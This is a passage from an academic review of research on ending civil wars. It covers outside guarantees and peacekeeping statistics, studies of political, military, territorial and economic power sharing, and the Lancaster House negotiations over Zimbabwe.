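The book again found that stronger outside guarantees went with weaker pacts. It also found some evidence that parties were more willing to offer each other a share of power when there was a guarantor. If guarantees and power sharing often occur together, it will be hard to tell from a few dozen wars how much each contributed. The book also defines a guarantee more loosely, so that a third party may either enforce the terms or only verify that the sides are keeping them. In 1997 Walter had expected observers without military backing to achieve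 little.

### Two cases that could change the result

In August 1979 the factions in Chad signed an accord that called for an amnesty, a broad transitional government and the dissolution of all armed forces. Guinea, Benin and Congo were to supply a neutral force to police the ceasefire. The new government took office in November, but the force did not arrive on schedule. By March 1980 the government had collapsed, and the war went on for another seven years.

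Walter cites this case as evidence that enforcement matters. Her table contains no failed guarantees, so she must have counted Chad as a war without one. But under her rules, a public promise can be a weak guarantee even if no troops come, so Chad arguably belongs among the guaranteed settlements. Her coding would make sense if the promise never met her conditions, for instance because no head of government made it publicly during the talks. Still, if promises count as guarantees only when the guarantor keeps them, the perfect record is less surprising, and less useful to a rebel leader who has to decide whether to trust a promise before the troops arrive.

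The five-year test also misses later failures. Fortna points out in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004) that peace often breaks down after more than five years, as it did in Sudan, where the 1972 settlement failed after 11. Counting Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success is even harder to justify, because historians usually date the country's civil war from 1975 to 1990, and Fortna lists a war there that ended only in 1991.

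Because the numbers are so small, reclassifying these two cases changes the result quite a lot:

| How the 17 negotiations are counted | Guaranteed settlements that held | Other negotiations that led to lasting peace | Correlation | Odds of a result this strong if guarantees made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's coding | 6 of 6 | 2 of 11 | 0.78 | 1 in 440 |
| Chad 1979 had a guarantee | 6 of 7 | 2 of 10 | 0.65 | 1 in 75 |
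| Lebanon 1976 also failed | 5 of 7 | 2 of 10 | 0.51 | 1 in 19 |

The relationship still usually holds, but not always. Events soon after the period Walter studied also suggest this. Dwyer's *Window for Peace* (2017) contrasts Mozambique's settlement with the one in Angola a year earlier. Angola's parties had also reached a comprehensive agreement, and the UN had promised to verify that they disbanded their forces, but the parties never carried it out and went back to fighting.

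### Did the guarantors choose easy cases?

Outside states choose which settlements to guarantee. If they choose only those where peace already looks likely, guaranteed settlements will last longer even if the guarantees have no effect. Walter recognised this objection and offered two replies.

She first looked only at the 17 wars with negotiations, and the correlation hardly fell. So the correlation can't be explained simply by guarantors appearing wherever enemies are already talking. But guarantors may still be able to tell which talks are likely to succeed, and join only those.

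Her second reply came from the history of the negotiations. In many cases the sides settled their political and economic issues first and then got stuck on security, when they should have signed as soon as they had settled their political quarrels if guarantees made no difference. Uganda's accord of December 1985, for example, created a new national army, divided the seats on the military council between government and rebels, and promised further power sharing. The parties asked Kenya, Tanzania, Britain and Canada for a peacekeeping force, but Britain and Canada declined, and nobody carried out the terms.

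The Ugandan case shows that the parties wanted a guarantor. It is weaker evidence that a guarantor would have saved the accord, since Britain and Canada may have stayed away because they expected it to fail. Dwyer studied decisions to give guarantees between 1989 and 2014 and found that outsiders were more likely to offer one if they believed the parties preferred a settlement to more fighting. The outsiders' own interests and capacity also mattered, which fits Walter's conditions for a credible guarantor.

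Researchers on peacekeeping have since tackled the selection problem with more cases and better methods. Most guarantees since the Cold War have been peacekeeping missions, and there are enough of these missions to compare similar wars with and without them. Not every mission is a guarantee, however. Dwyer notes that some only organise elections or deliver aid, and do nothing to protect a side that is giving up its weapons.

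### What happened after peacekeepers arrived

Fortna examined 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars, following each until fighting resumed or 1999 ended. At first sight, peacekeepers seemed to make almost no difference. War resumed in 31 of 74 cases without them (42 percent) and in 16 of 41 cases with them (39 percent). Periods with a UN mission had a slightly worse record than periods without one.

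She also found that, after the Cold War, missions sent with the parties' consent were much less likely to follow an outright victory, which usually produces a more stable peace because the loser can no longer fight. They were also less likely to follow a formal treaty than an informal truce, and they seldom went to countries with large armies. Peacekeepers therefore tended to get difficult cases, which would make their work look less effective than it was. Among wars that ended after 1989 without a clear winner, fighting resumed in 8 of 16 cases without UN peacekeepers and 8 of 23 with them.

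To account for several such differences at once, she used a model that estimates the risk of war resuming at a given moment if peace has lasted until then. The model compares that risk with and without peacekeepers, adjusting for the war's outcome, length and death toll, the country's wealth and other factors. Over the whole period since the Second World War, peacekeepers reduced the risk by about a third, but that result could easily have been due to chance. After 1989, they reduced it by 68 percent.

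That second figure is statistically significant, though far from precise. The model had only 51 cases to work with, and its margin of error allows for anything from a 4 percent reduction to almost 90 percent. The estimates for each type of mission rest on even fewer cases:

| Type of mission after 1989 | Cases in which war resumed | Estimated reduction in risk while the mission was present |
|---|---|---|
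| No peacekeepers | 9 of 21 | – |
| Observers, usually unarmed | 1 of 7 | 81% |
| Traditional force, lightly armed | 3 of 8 | 86% |
| Multidimensional mission, with a large civilian staff | 2 of 7 | 53% |
| Enforcement mission, authorised to impose peace | 5 of 12 | 43% |

Observers and lightly armed troops did at least as well as heavily armed enforcement missions, which one would not expect if guarantees worked mainly by threatening to punish whoever cheats. The lighter missions may help by showing each side that the other is keeping its word, which matters when both suspect hidden weapons. But every enforcement mission went to a war with at least three factions, which made its work harder, so the comparison cannot show whether force is less useful than information.

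The 68 percent figure covers only the time a mission is in the country. When Fortna also counted peace that continued after missions left, the reduction rose to 84 percent. At least some missions therefore seem to have left behind a peace that could last without them, as a disarming party would need. Yet her tests also suggested that the effect faded with time, presumably as missions went home. The period after missions leave matters most to a declining party, and her data follow few of the post-1989 cases for even ten years.

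Studies can adjust only for differences they measure, and no dataset records how sincerely the leaders wanted peace. Dwyer's finding suggests that outsiders try to judge that sincerity. Fortna's evidence that peacekeepers get hard cases is reassuring but incomplete, because a war can look hard in the data while its leaders are privately ready to stop.

Later results have mostly been favourable. Craig (2007), in *Pay for Peace*, reported Fortna's later estimate that UN peacekeepers since the Cold War had cut the chance of renewed fighting within five years by 50 to 80 percent. Hegre, Hultman and Mokleiv Nygård (2019), in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, looked beyond countries where wars had just ended. They estimated how missions affect the start, escalation, continuation and return of conflict, then used those estimates to simulate different UN policies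 for 2001 to 2013. In the simulations, spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates would have cut major armed conflict by up to two-thirds compared with having no missions, and saved 150,000 lives. Any error in the underlying estimates carries over into these simulated figures, and much of the benefit they measure is unrelated to guaranteeing a settlement.

The evidence had become strong enough for Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) to argue, in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, that researchers should stop asking whether peacekeeping works and ask how, when and why it does. Two of the three had produced the early studies showing that it works, so they were not neutral reviewers, but they acknowledged well-known problems in the research.

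Campbell and Cunningham (2025), in *UN Peacekeeping is in Decline, What Does this Mean for Global Governance?*, accept that most studies find less violence where there are more and better-equipped peacekeepers, but they doubt that the troops alone explain it. Aid agencies, mediators and civilian advisers usually work alongside a mission, and most datasets do not count them. The UN also sends political missions without troops, which datasets usually record as no mission.

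Studies of UN peacekeeping face a further selection problem that a comparison of war zones would miss. The UN Security Council can send peacekeepers only if none of its five permanent members objects. Every UN mission therefore began with some agreement among the great powers, and the same agreement may have helped to restrain the warring parties. If so, part of the measured success of peacekeeping is due to a period of unusual cooperation among those powers, and missions sent by divided powers might do less well.

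### Fewer guarantors

That cooperation has since weakened. According to Campbell and Cunningham, the UN has not authorised a new peacekeeping operation since 2014, when it sent one to the Central African Republic. Rivalry among the permanent members is one reason. Host governments have also become more willing to withdraw their consent, as happened in Mali and in Sudan's Darfur region.

In *Developments and Trends in Multilateral Peace Operations, 2025*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Pfeifer Cruz and van der Lijn (2026) counted 78,633 people serving in peace operations worldwide in December 2025. That was 17 percent fewer than a year earlier, 49 percent fewer than in December 2016, and the lowest December total since at least 2000. The steepest cuts came late in the year because major donors had paid the UN late or not at all. Peacekeeping operations began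 their budget year in July 2025 about $2 billion short, so the UN cut uniformed personnel by around a quarter. The UN force in Lebanon, which still had about 8,000 people at the end of 2025, will begin to withdraw when its final mandate expires on December 31, 2026.

The programme that Hegre and colleagues simulated would have cost about $15 billion a year. The UN's approved peacekeeping budget for 2025–26 is $5.4 billion.

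A shortage of money and troops also makes the remaining promises harder to believe. The international security mission in Haiti, which was fighting gangs rather than guaranteeing a peace treaty, had a planned strength of 2,500 but only 737 uniformed personnel when it closed in September 2025. Its successor is allowed up to 5,550 but began with roughly as many as the first mission had at its close. A rebel group that sees this has good reason to ask for troops on the ground before it disarms, as Angola's rebels once did.

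Other states may take the UN's place. PeaceRep's *Third parties as peace actors*, a 2026 summary of research from a consortium led by the University of Edinburgh, finds that regional powers such as Turkey, Qatar and Egypt have become more prominent in peacemaking, and that nobody can now assume that international organisations or Western states will act as guarantors. Some of the new mediators arm one side while they mediate. A state can favour one side and still serve as a guarantor, but if it is helping that side to win, it will struggle to convince the other side that it would punish its ally.

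### Peace without a guarantor

Many wars stop without any guarantor. Wagner (2026), in *Conflict Resolution in the Age of Disengagement*, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to wars that end informally, when violence fades and front lines settle but nobody signs a treaty or disarms. Governments tolerate armed groups in certain areas, and the groups accept limited self-rule instead of pressing for more. Nearly half of these informal endings have not led to renewed civil war, and a third have lasted long term. Where war did resume, the peace before it often lasted a decade or more.

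These figures count against the strongest reading of Walter's results, that peace short of victory nearly always needs an outsider. They are less encouraging as a forecast, because more than half of informal endings led to another war. That share is close to the one in Fortna's data, where half of the wars that ended after 1989 with neither a clear winner nor UN peacekeepers resumed.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because Walter's theory is about enemies who must disarm and merge their forces. In an informal truce, both sides keep their weapons and usually their territory. Wagner likewise thinks such arrangements last when the balance of power gives each side a reason to hold back. Selection probably matters too, since enemies may drift into an informal truce mainly where neither could easily win. The same approach might fail in a country where one side was much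 stronger.

An informal truce is risky for a declining party, which can keep its weapons and territory only as long as the government would lose more than it gained by attacking. If the government grows stronger, the truce provides no outside force, guaranteed income or share in the national army to offset the party's growing weakness.

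## Statistical studies of power sharing

A power-sharing pact is meant to give a declining party lasting protection, which an informal truce lacks. Hartzell and Hoddie have studied for about two decades whether such pacts keep the peace. Their best-known finding is that settlements last longer when they provide for sharing more kinds of power. Other researchers have tested this finding on different lists of wars and agreements, and some parts of it have held up much better than others.

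### Counting the kinds of power sharing

Hartzell and Hoddie began this research with Donald Rothchild. *Stabilizing the Peace after Civil War* (2001) covers 38 civil war settlements negotiated between 1945 and 1998. They used survival analysis, the kind of method Fortna used to estimate the risk that war will resume. It can include cases where peace was still holding when the records ended, by treating the length of peace so far as a minimum. After allowing for differences between the wars and countries, they found that peace lasted longer where the settlement promised territorial autonomy and where an outsider guaranteed the settlement.

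The result for guarantees has held up better than the result for autonomy. *Rethinking models of civil war settlement* repeated the analysis with a different list of wars, a broader definition of conflict and a stricter test of when a conflict had ended. Among settlements that had held for at least six months, autonomy mattered much less, but outside guarantors still mattered a lot. Much of the original result for autonomy may have come from settlements that lacked it and collapsed almost at once.

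In 2003, Hartzell and Hoddie returned to the 38 settlements and counted how many of the four kinds of power sharing each one contained. Peace tended to last longer after settlements that contained more of them. They argue that leaving one out is dangerous, because a share of the cabinet gives one side little protection in a country with frequent coups if the other side keeps the whole army. They also think that each extra concession is a credible sign of commitment because it requires a sacrifice.

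Counting power-sharing provisions is a crude way to measure protection. A single reserved ministry scores the same as half the army, although half the army would have far more effect on who would win a new war.

The other 2003 study, in which Hoddie and Hartzell linked lasting peace to full implementation of military terms, covers 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996. Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a return to war also stops the parties from merging their armies. Some parties may therefore have failed to carry out the terms because the peace was already failing.

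The 2007 book *Crafting Peace* combines this work and extends it to 1999. Hartzell and Hoddie report that fighting resumed after 58 percent of military victories and 34 percent of negotiated settlements. They warn against reading too much into this comparison because many settlements were recent. When their records ended, peace had lasted 50 years in Greece but only seven months in Kosovo.

In the book's main test, the number of kinds of power sharing was the most consistent predictor of lasting peace. The test controlled for whether the war was ethnic, its length and intensity, the country's living standards and level of democracy, the presence of peacekeepers, and whether the Cold War was still going on. But war returned after only 20 of the 53 wars that ended in any kind of negotiated agreement. That is fewer than three failures for each factor in the test, and statisticians often recommend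 about ten. The book is therefore better evidence that power sharing and peace are associated than of how large the effect is.

Hartzell and Hoddie also compare Angola and the Philippines. Angola's agreements contained few or no kinds of power sharing, and each soon broke down. The 1996 agreement between the Philippine government and the Moro National Liberation Front contained all four kinds, and peace between the two lasted. But the rival Moro Islamic Liberation Front kept fighting and did not reach its own comprehensive settlement until 2014, so even an agreement with all four kinds may protect only the peace between its signatories.

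### A test on newer agreements

Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues (2020), in *The dataset of political agreements in internal conflicts (PAIC)*, repeated the book's analysis on a much larger collection of 286 agreements signed between 1989 and 2016. They used the same statistical model and controls, except the Cold War control. Their count runs from zero to six and covers political, military and economic power sharing, plus shares in the courts, the civil service and commissions. They left out territorial self-rule because a region that governs itself does not make decisions jointly with its former enemy.

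Each additional kind of power sharing was associated with a 17 percent lower risk of renewed conflict, but the margin of error runs from 41 percent lower to 19 percent higher. This range is compatible with Hartzell and Hoddie's finding, but also with no effect.

Fontana and colleagues tested the six kinds separately and found that only commissions made a statistically significant difference. A commission handles one part of a settlement. For example, the government, the armed movements, the UN and African organisations all had seats on the ceasefire commission in Burundi's 2000 agreement. Agreements that gave the rival groups seats on commissions had a 72 percent lower risk of renewed conflict at any given moment, but they were only 8 percent more likely to survive than agreements without any power sharing. This implies that roughly nine in ten agreements would have survived the period anyway.

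Commissions could plausibly help. The parties often set them up soon after signing, so this part of the pact is more likely to be carried out, and a commission can take the blame for decisions that leaders dare not make. But the finding was unexpected, and testing many things at once makes chance results more likely. Even if none of the six kinds had any effect, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would pass the usual test for significance.

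### Political power sharing

Seats in government, the form of power sharing most people think of, have a poor record in this research. DeRouen, Lea and Wallensteen (2009), in *The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements*, studied agreements from 1989 to 2005, controlling for democracy, the intensity of the war, income and the type of agreement. Political power-sharing terms did not make agreements last longer. If anything, agreements with these terms were shorter-lived, though that could easily have been chance.

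*Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection* (Johnson, 2020) argues convincingly that rebels who expect to lose the first election after a political pact have good reason to return to war before they give up their weapons. Many pacts create a coalition government that lasts only until that election, and the sitting government usually has an advantage in it because it controls the state's money and institutions. A permanent guarantee, such as reserved seats in parliament or a veto over major laws, makes losing an election less dangerous.

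To test this idea, Johnson collected 124 settlements signed between 1975 and 2015 and looked separately at the 168 pairs of government and rebel group that signed them. Johnson counted a settlement as successful if fighting between the pair stopped within six months and did not return for at least five years, which happened in 43 percent of pairs. In Johnson's model, the chance of success for an otherwise average conflict is 58 percent without power sharing, 22 percent with a temporary coalition, and 94 percent with lasting constitutional guarantees.

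The Democratic Republic of Congo shows how a temporary pact can fail. Its 2003 agreement divided the presidency and four vice-presidencies among the country's rivals, but only until elections in 2006. The Congolese Rally for Democracy, one of the main rebel movements, won less than 5 percent of the vote, and a new rebellion helped its leaders keep their influence in the east. In Burundi, by contrast, a later agreement gave the Tutsi minority a larger share of seats than its share of the population and required a two-thirds majority for major laws, so Tutsi leaders could lose an election without losing all their power.

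These estimates are probably too favorable. Johnson lists 16 African power-sharing settlements from 1990 to 2005, and all eight with constitutional guarantees succeeded while all eight with temporary coalitions failed. Some of the eight successes have other explanations. Angola's rebels were close to defeat when they signed their 2002 agreement, weeks after government troops had killed their leader, Jonas Savimbi. Mozambique also counts as a constitutional settlement, although FRELIMO refused to form a coalition after it won the 1994 election. Enemies who can agree on a permanent constitution may also have been closer to peace already.

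### Military power sharing

DeRouen, Lea and Wallensteen found that agreements lasted longer if they brought rebels into the national army. This fits Hartzell and Hoddie's results, but Hartzell and Hoddie think military terms work because they require sacrifices that only a side that wants peace will make. DeRouen and colleagues think these terms work because they demand relatively little of the government, which then has less reason to abandon them. A mediator who believed Hartzell and Hoddie would ask the government for more demanding concessions, while one who believed DeRouen and colleagues would look for concessions that the government could keep more easily.

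Success may also depend heavily on who commands the soldiers. In Johnson's data, 52 percent of settlements brought ordinary rebel fighters into the army, but only 19 percent gave rebel leaders a place in the high command, the officer corps or the defence ministry. The estimated chance of success was 29 percent for an average settlement that only merged the troops, and 82 percent for one that also shared command. This fits the bargaining model. A rebel movement that puts its soldiers under enemy command loses its ability to punish a broken promise, but it may keep some of that ability if its own officers stay in command.

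Fontana and colleagues found no benefit from military terms, and their estimates point towards a higher risk of war. This may be partly because their military category combines command posts with places for ordinary soldiers. It may also be because, as Paine warns, a group can use its share of the army to seize the rest. Johnson's measure is not well suited to detecting that danger, because it records whether a rebel group resumes fighting the government, and a coup by former rebel officers might not count.

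### Territorial power sharing

Regional self-rule does better than seats in government in most of these studies. DeRouen, Lea and Wallensteen found that autonomy made agreements last longer. In Johnson's model, the chance of success was 67 percent for a settlement that devolved power to regions, 53 percent for one that gave rebels a lasting share of central government or military command, and 92 percent for one that did both. The 92 percent figure gives some support to Hartzell and Hoddie's view that different kinds of power sharing reinforce each other.

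Political pacts often combine self-rule with vetoes, but the two may have opposite effects on the risk that war resumes. *Breaking the Cycle of "Civil" Violence* (Yılmaz 2007) followed 144 civil wars that ended after 1945, 77 of which had relapsed by the end of 2004. Just after the war, countries with some form of federalism or regional autonomy had about a 61 percent lower risk of relapse than other countries, and this advantage shrank very slowly. Each additional person or body able to block a government decision raised the risk by 16 percent. These estimates controlled for territorial demands, ethnic diversity, income, natural resource exports, outside enforcement and how the war had ended.

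Yılmaz explains the effect of vetoes by arguing that the sides accept them to stop a destructive war and then find that they cannot lawfully change the system once peace returns. Bosnia is an extreme example. Yılmaz counts four actors there who can block decisions: the Bosniak, Croat and Serb members of the presidency, and the international High Representative, who has extensive powers.

This fits poorly with Johnson's finding, since some of the constitutional guarantees Johnson counts are vetoes. Perhaps reserved seats and jobs reassure a minority while vetoes bring deadlock. But the evidence against vetoes is weak. Yılmaz counted genocide and forced changes of regime as relapses, along with renewed civil war. When Yılmaz counted only renewed civil war, the estimates for autonomy and vetoes were still in the same directions, but both could have been due to chance.

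Some critics think autonomy is not enough. *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism* (Chapman and Roeder 2007) compared the aftermath of wars between groups that each wanted their own nation-state. It found that partition into separate countries was more likely to keep the peace than autonomy within one country. Autonomy could still be better than no autonomy, which is the comparison most other studies make. Partition is also of little use to enemies who live in the same towns, or who both want to govern the whole country.

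### Economic power sharing

Economic terms have received less attention, partly because the category is broad. It can include a region's share of oil revenue, a job scheme for former fighters or a general promise to build roads. Fontana and colleagues' estimate is too imprecise to show whether economic power sharing helps or harms.

D'Amico (2025), in *Private goods for peace*, separates promises that would benefit the whole country from those that benefit former fighters directly. Most promises of economic development made no difference to how long peace lasted. Fiscal federalism, which gives regional governments their own powers over taxes and spending, was associated with more durable peace. So was economic reintegration, which helps former fighters return to civilian life through measures such as training and direct payments. D'Amico accounts for possible selection bias and for how fully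 the parties carried out their agreements.

The two successful terms probably help in different ways. Training and payments can support former fighters in the first years after they disarm, when returning to fighting may be their easiest way to earn a living. Fiscal federalism can give a region money that does not depend on a yearly decision in the capital, which matters more to a declining party. A promise of national development does neither, and it is often hard to tell when a government has broken it.

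### Written rules and actual behaviour

All of these terms have to be carried out, and a written rule can remain in law long after the power sharing it set up has ended. Cyprus's 1960 constitution, for example, gave Turkish Cypriots a large share of central government and is technically still in force, but the island has been divided since 1974. Sambanis (2020) points out in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building* that one widely used dataset nevertheless lists Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 among the best examples of inclusive power sharing.

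Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019), in *Power Sharing*, measured formal power-sharing rules separately from leaders' behaviour, such as including other ethnic groups in government. They found that formal rules affect the risk of ethnic conflict mostly through the power-sharing behaviour they bring about, so a rule that leaders ignore probably does little good. The study covers ethnic conflict worldwide, including in countries without a recent civil war, so it does not show how quickly a new settlement can change the behaviour of recent enemies.

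*From Words to Deeds* found that peace was more likely to last where the parties carried out the military and territorial terms of their peace agreements, while carrying out political terms made no clear difference. The study has the same weakness as Hoddie and Hartzell's study of 16 agreements, because parties who are already getting along will find it easier to keep their promises.

Angola shows how hard it can be to judge even a single case. Hartzell and Hoddie suggest that the 1991 agreement failed partly because neither side finished disarming and demobilising. Johnson writes that the parties were keeping to schedule until the first round of the 1992 presidential election, when UNITA's leader saw that he was losing and went back to war. Hartzell and Hoddie's account suggests that disarmament needed better monitoring, while Johnson's suggests that the agreement needed to offer the election's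 loser more.

Drafters can at least make a broken promise easier to recognise. Fontana and colleagues distinguish terms that only express an intention from terms that set a deadline, a procedure or a definite result. Lebanon's 1989 agreement, for example, set the size of parliament at 108 seats, divided equally between Christians and Muslims. That is easier to check than a promise of "broad representation", whose meaning the parties could dispute.

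### The case against power sharing

Some researchers doubt that pacts cause the peace that follows them, including Paulina Pospieszna and Gerald Schneider, who titled a 2013 article *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-Sharing"*. The main difficulty is that nobody assigns pacts to countries at random. Sambanis concludes that the usual cross-country studies cannot identify the effect of power sharing.

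One important difference is the strength of the rebels. Sambanis's review finds that power sharing is more likely where the government's challengers are relatively strong. Strong rebels can demand more in a settlement and punish a government that breaks it, so their strength could explain both why a settlement includes power sharing and why peace lasts. Johnson looked for this pattern and found no clear evidence that the balance of strength, or other features of a war, predicted which settlements would include power sharing. This makes that explanation less likely, but measures of rebel strength are rough.

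Pacts and outside help tend to occur together, as they do in Walter's data. Sambanis cites work by William Nomikos showing that pacts with fixed shares of office are more common where the UN has intervened.

Selection can also make power sharing look worse than it is. Most power-sharing agreements are followed by violence within a year, but Rauh and Mueller (2023) point out that countries usually sign them during repeated cycles of violence. They therefore used their own conflict forecasts to match countries that signed an agreement with countries that faced the same risk but did not sign. According to Economic Policy's summary of the research, *Power-sharing agreements*, signing reduced the chance of violence by 20 percentage points and battle deaths by 60 percent. Agreements worked best when they covered the main issues and the parties were still talking to each other.

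This is probably the best available answer to the sceptics, but it is incomplete. As in the peacekeeping studies, the data do not show which leaders had privately decided to stop fighting, and those leaders are more likely to sign. This objection applies especially to the finding about parties who keep talking.

Critics also worry about the long-term effects of power sharing. Fixed shares for each group can make wartime divisions permanent and reward the leaders who used violence. A group left out of the coalition may take up arms to get in, and former enemies inside it may continue their struggle. Johnson notes that violence has returned to Lebanon, Mali and Mozambique, which observers once considered stable democracies. Johnson counts Mali and Mozambique as successes because the violence came after the five-year test had ended.

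### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree about which countries have shared power. Fearon and Laitin count nine cases after civil wars since 1945, while Hartzell and Hoddie count more than 30 over roughly the same period. The counts differ largely because Hartzell and Hoddie include agreements that promised power sharing but collapsed before anyone took office, whereas Fearon and Laitin look at whether the parties shared power in practice.

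Narrower definitions create further differences. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* counts only arrangements in which leaders of different ethnic groups have real influence over central government. That excludes Sierra Leone, where the power sharing was not between ethnic groups. Nigeria is hard to classify because its federal states cut across the areas where ethnic groups live, so federalism gives those groups less self-rule than the constitution might suggest.

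The studies also follow different things and define failure differently:

| Study | What it follows | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| DeRouen and colleagues | Peace agreements, 1989–2005 | A party abandons the agreement, or a new agreement replaces it |
| Yılmaz | 144 civil wars that ended after 1945 | Renewed civil war, genocide, political mass killing or a forced change of regime |
| Johnson | 168 pairs of government and rebel group | Fighting between the pair lasts more than six months after signing, or returns within five years |
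| Fontana and colleagues | 286 political agreements, 1989–2016 | Violent conflict resumes within five years |

These choices can change the results. DeRouen and colleagues record a failure when two sides replace a weak agreement with a better one, even if there is no fighting. Johnson records a success for a rebel group that keeps its agreement, even if the country is still at war with another group.

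The results of these studies can depend on which wars they include. Benjamin Graham, Michael Miller and Kaare Strøm found that, after civil wars, sharing central government helped democracies survive, while regional autonomy made them more likely to fail. Sambanis repeated their analysis with a different list of conflicts, which changed the countries and years that counted as post-war. That change alone greatly altered the results. Sambanis also found substantial support for the view that autonomy makes a return to war less likely.

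### What holds up across datasets

Regional self-rule has the broadest support. It was associated with longer peace in the 2001 study, DeRouen and colleagues' study of agreements, Yılmaz's main results, Johnson's study of settlements and Sambanis's reanalysis. These researchers used different lists of cases and different definitions of failure, so their agreement adds some support. But the effect weakened when researchers left out settlements that failed within months or counted only renewed civil war, so its size remains very uncertain.

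Temporary coalitions have the weakest record, and a side that gives up its weapons in return for a ministry until the next election takes a large risk. Permanent guarantees and posts in the military command look much more promising, but the evidence for both comes mainly from Johnson. Hartzell and Hoddie's broader claim, that more kinds of power sharing are better, may well be right, but the effect was not statistically significant in the largest replication.

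None of these studies directly measures whether a side expected to decline, though Johnson's data on the size of government armies come closest. Without power sharing, a settlement's estimated chance of success fell quickly as the government's army grew. With constitutional guarantees, it stayed above 90 percent even when the army was larger and the war had been deadlier than average. But Johnson measured each army in the year before the signing, so the rebels already knew that they faced a strong government and could bargain with that in mind. A declining party has to worry about how strong the government will become after the bargain.

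## Case studies of outside guarantors in Zimbabwe and Rwanda

Walter followed the negotiations in Zimbabwe and Rwanda closely because a dataset can record that foreign troops arrived and that peace lasted, but not whether the rebels had asked for the troops or waited for them before coming out of hiding. She wanted to see whether fear of what would follow a treaty drove the parties' decisions, whether they sought an outside guarantee against it, and whether they carried out the terms once the guarantor arrived.

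This kind of evidence has its own weaknesses. Negotiators exaggerate their fears to get better terms, and winners tend to remember events in a way that suits them. A success and a catastrophe will also differ in many ways besides the guarantor. Still, if none of the negotiators had worried about security, that would count heavily against Walter's theory.

### What Zimbabwe's rebels asked for

In 1965 the white government of Rhodesia, a British colony, illegally declared independence to avoid majority rule. Two black nationalist movements, Robert Mugabe's ZANU and Joshua Nkomo's ZAPU, fought the government through the 1970s and later negotiated together as the Patriotic Front. By 1979 the country had a black prime minister, Bishop Abel Muzorewa, but whites still held 28 of the 100 seats in the lower house and the war continued. Britain, still the legal sovereign, invited both sides to a conference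 at Lancaster House in London that September.

Both sides had worried about the transition for years. Ian Smith, the white leader, said in 1976 that a settlement depended on white control of the army and police during the transition. In 1977 Mugabe said he would rather the Patriotic Front held the army and Smith held every seat in parliament than the reverse. Walter also quotes the Patriotic Front's published list of essential requirements for the transition, which included an army and a police force that each combined men from both sides and worked alongside UN peacekeepers and UN police.

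It got much less under the terms in the conference report, *Southern Rhodesia Constitutional Conference Held at Lancaster House* (1979). The armies would stay separate through the election, and the new government would decide their future. Until independence, a British governor would hold all executive and legislative power, and Muzorewa's ministers would stop exercising theirs. The Rhodesian forces would pull back to the area around their bases. The guerrillas inside the country would report to rendezvous points and then travel to as many as 15 assembly places. The ceasefire would begin at midnight on December 28, and the guerrillas would have until January 4 to report.

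The guerrillas could keep their weapons and stay under their own commanders. But they survived by being hard to find, and the plan would gather them at known locations. By British estimates, the two sides' forces were also far from equal in number. The Patriotic Front asked repeatedly where the Rhodesian forces would be, whether they would encircle the assembly places, and whether there were enough places for all its fighters.

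Britain addressed some of these fears by putting the assembly places in the guerrillas' own areas of operation, away from Rhodesian bases, and by keeping the police and the army away from the collection points. Walter notes that many of the assembly places were therefore near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, so the guerrillas could escape if the Rhodesians attacked.

Britain also sent a force of about 1,200 troops, mostly British, with others from Australia, New Zealand, Kenya and Fiji. According to Walter, the Patriotic Front signed only after Britain agreed to send this force and keep it there until a new government was in place. Mugabe later called its presence in the assembly areas "the really vital element", because it stopped the Rhodesian forces and their South African allies from attacking. Well over 10,000 guerrillas reported to the assembly areas in early January.

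Mugabe's remark comes from an interview published in 1990, long after he had won, but it matches what his delegation asked for at the time. The timetable of the talks is less convincing evidence that they got stuck on security. The argument over the ceasefire went on until December 15, nine days after Britain enacted the new constitution, but security came last partly because the chairman, British foreign secretary Lord Carrington, had insisted from the first day that the conference agree on the constitution before anything else.

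### Was Britain really a guarantor?

On December 11 Carrington told the conference that no outside force could guarantee the ceasefire. He said the monitoring force would observe and report, and would carry weapons only for self-defense. It would not compel the two sides to keep the peace or protect one from the other. Yet in the same statement he assured the Patriotic Front that its assembled fighters would be in no danger of attack. Walter counts this as a guarantee of moderate strength.

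Britain clearly had its own stake in the outcome, which is one of Walter's three conditions. Rhodesia was its legal responsibility, and the Commonwealth governments had agreed that August on how the dispute should end. Britain also signalled resolve by sending a governor to run the country and placing soldiers in the guerrillas' camps, where any attack would probably have killed some of those soldiers.

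The condition about force is harder to judge. Walter writes that Britain overshadowed Zimbabwe, and Britain was the stronger country overall. But Britain had not used force against the white government in 1965 or over the next 14 years, and 1,200 lightly armed monitors could not have defeated either army.

The ceasefire agreement partly made up for this. If one side broke the ceasefire repeatedly, the governor could act against it with "the forces which have accepted his authority". A side that cheated therefore risked an attack by its enemy's army, acting lawfully on British orders. Britain needed few soldiers of its own to make that threat believable, since the enemy would have been glad to carry it out. The arrangement favoured the Rhodesian forces, which were already organised and in their bases, so the Patriotic Front had to trust the governor to be fair.

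It also helped that Mozambique and Zambia, which had suffered heavily for sheltering the guerrillas, wanted the war to end, and that both sides had some hope of doing well in the election. Mugabe's party won 57 of the 80 seats open to black voters in February 1980, so he never had to decide whether to accept defeat. The Rhodesian commanders faced that decision and accepted the result, although their army was still intact.

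The guarantee ended when Zimbabwe became independent that April. The war between the white government and the Patriotic Front did not resume, so Walter counts the settlement as a success. But the two movements in the Patriotic Front soon fell out. From 1983 an army brigade loyal to Mugabe killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where Nkomo had most of his support, and in December 1987 Nkomo agreed to merge his party into Mugabe's. The settlement had treated the two movements as one side, so it gave the weaker one no protection from the other.

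### Zimbabwe's white minority

Zimbabwe's whites were a declining party. They had run the country for decades but were about 3 percent of the population, so under majority rule they would lose every national election, even if they kept their weapons.

Zimbabwe's new constitution gave whites 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house and 10 of the 40 in the Senate. This was a generous share for such a small group, but it gave them little power. Most constitutional amendments needed 70 votes in the lower house, which the other 80 members could supply on their own. The Senate could delay an amendment for 180 days but not stop it.

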